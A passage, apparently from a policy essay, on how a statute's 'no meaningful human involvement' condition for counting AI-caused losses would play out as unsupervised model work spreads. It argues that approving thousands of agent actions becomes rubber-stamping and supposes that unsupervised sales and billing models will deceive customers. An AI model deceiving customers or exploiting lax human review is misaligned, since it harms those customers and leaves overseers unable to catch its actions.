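The other inference is that the condition of no meaningful human involvement will exclude fewer losses as unsupervised work becomes more common, even if the statute doesn't change. Johansmeyer's data include 19 events that would count if models had acted alone. If models had been unsupervised in a tenth of them, about two would count, and if in half, nine or ten would.

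Supervision may also weaken even where a person is nominally supervising. The 17,600 actions at Hugging Face average about one every 25 seconds over five full days. A person who had to approve each of them would soon approve them without reading them.

One good reply is that people who use models for their own ends have reasons to stay involved, as the spies did in 2025, because they care which systems the model enters and what it retrieves. Another is that if unsupervised attacks do become common, the definition will cover more losses because models will be doing more of what legislators were worried about.

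The second reply is less convincing for theft, which is the pathway's weak point. If companies routinely let models run their sales and billing unsupervised, some of those models will probably deceive customers, and more cases of ordinary fraud will count. The list would still exclude genuine accidents about as well as it does now, because they fail the as-if-human test whether or not someone is supervising the model.
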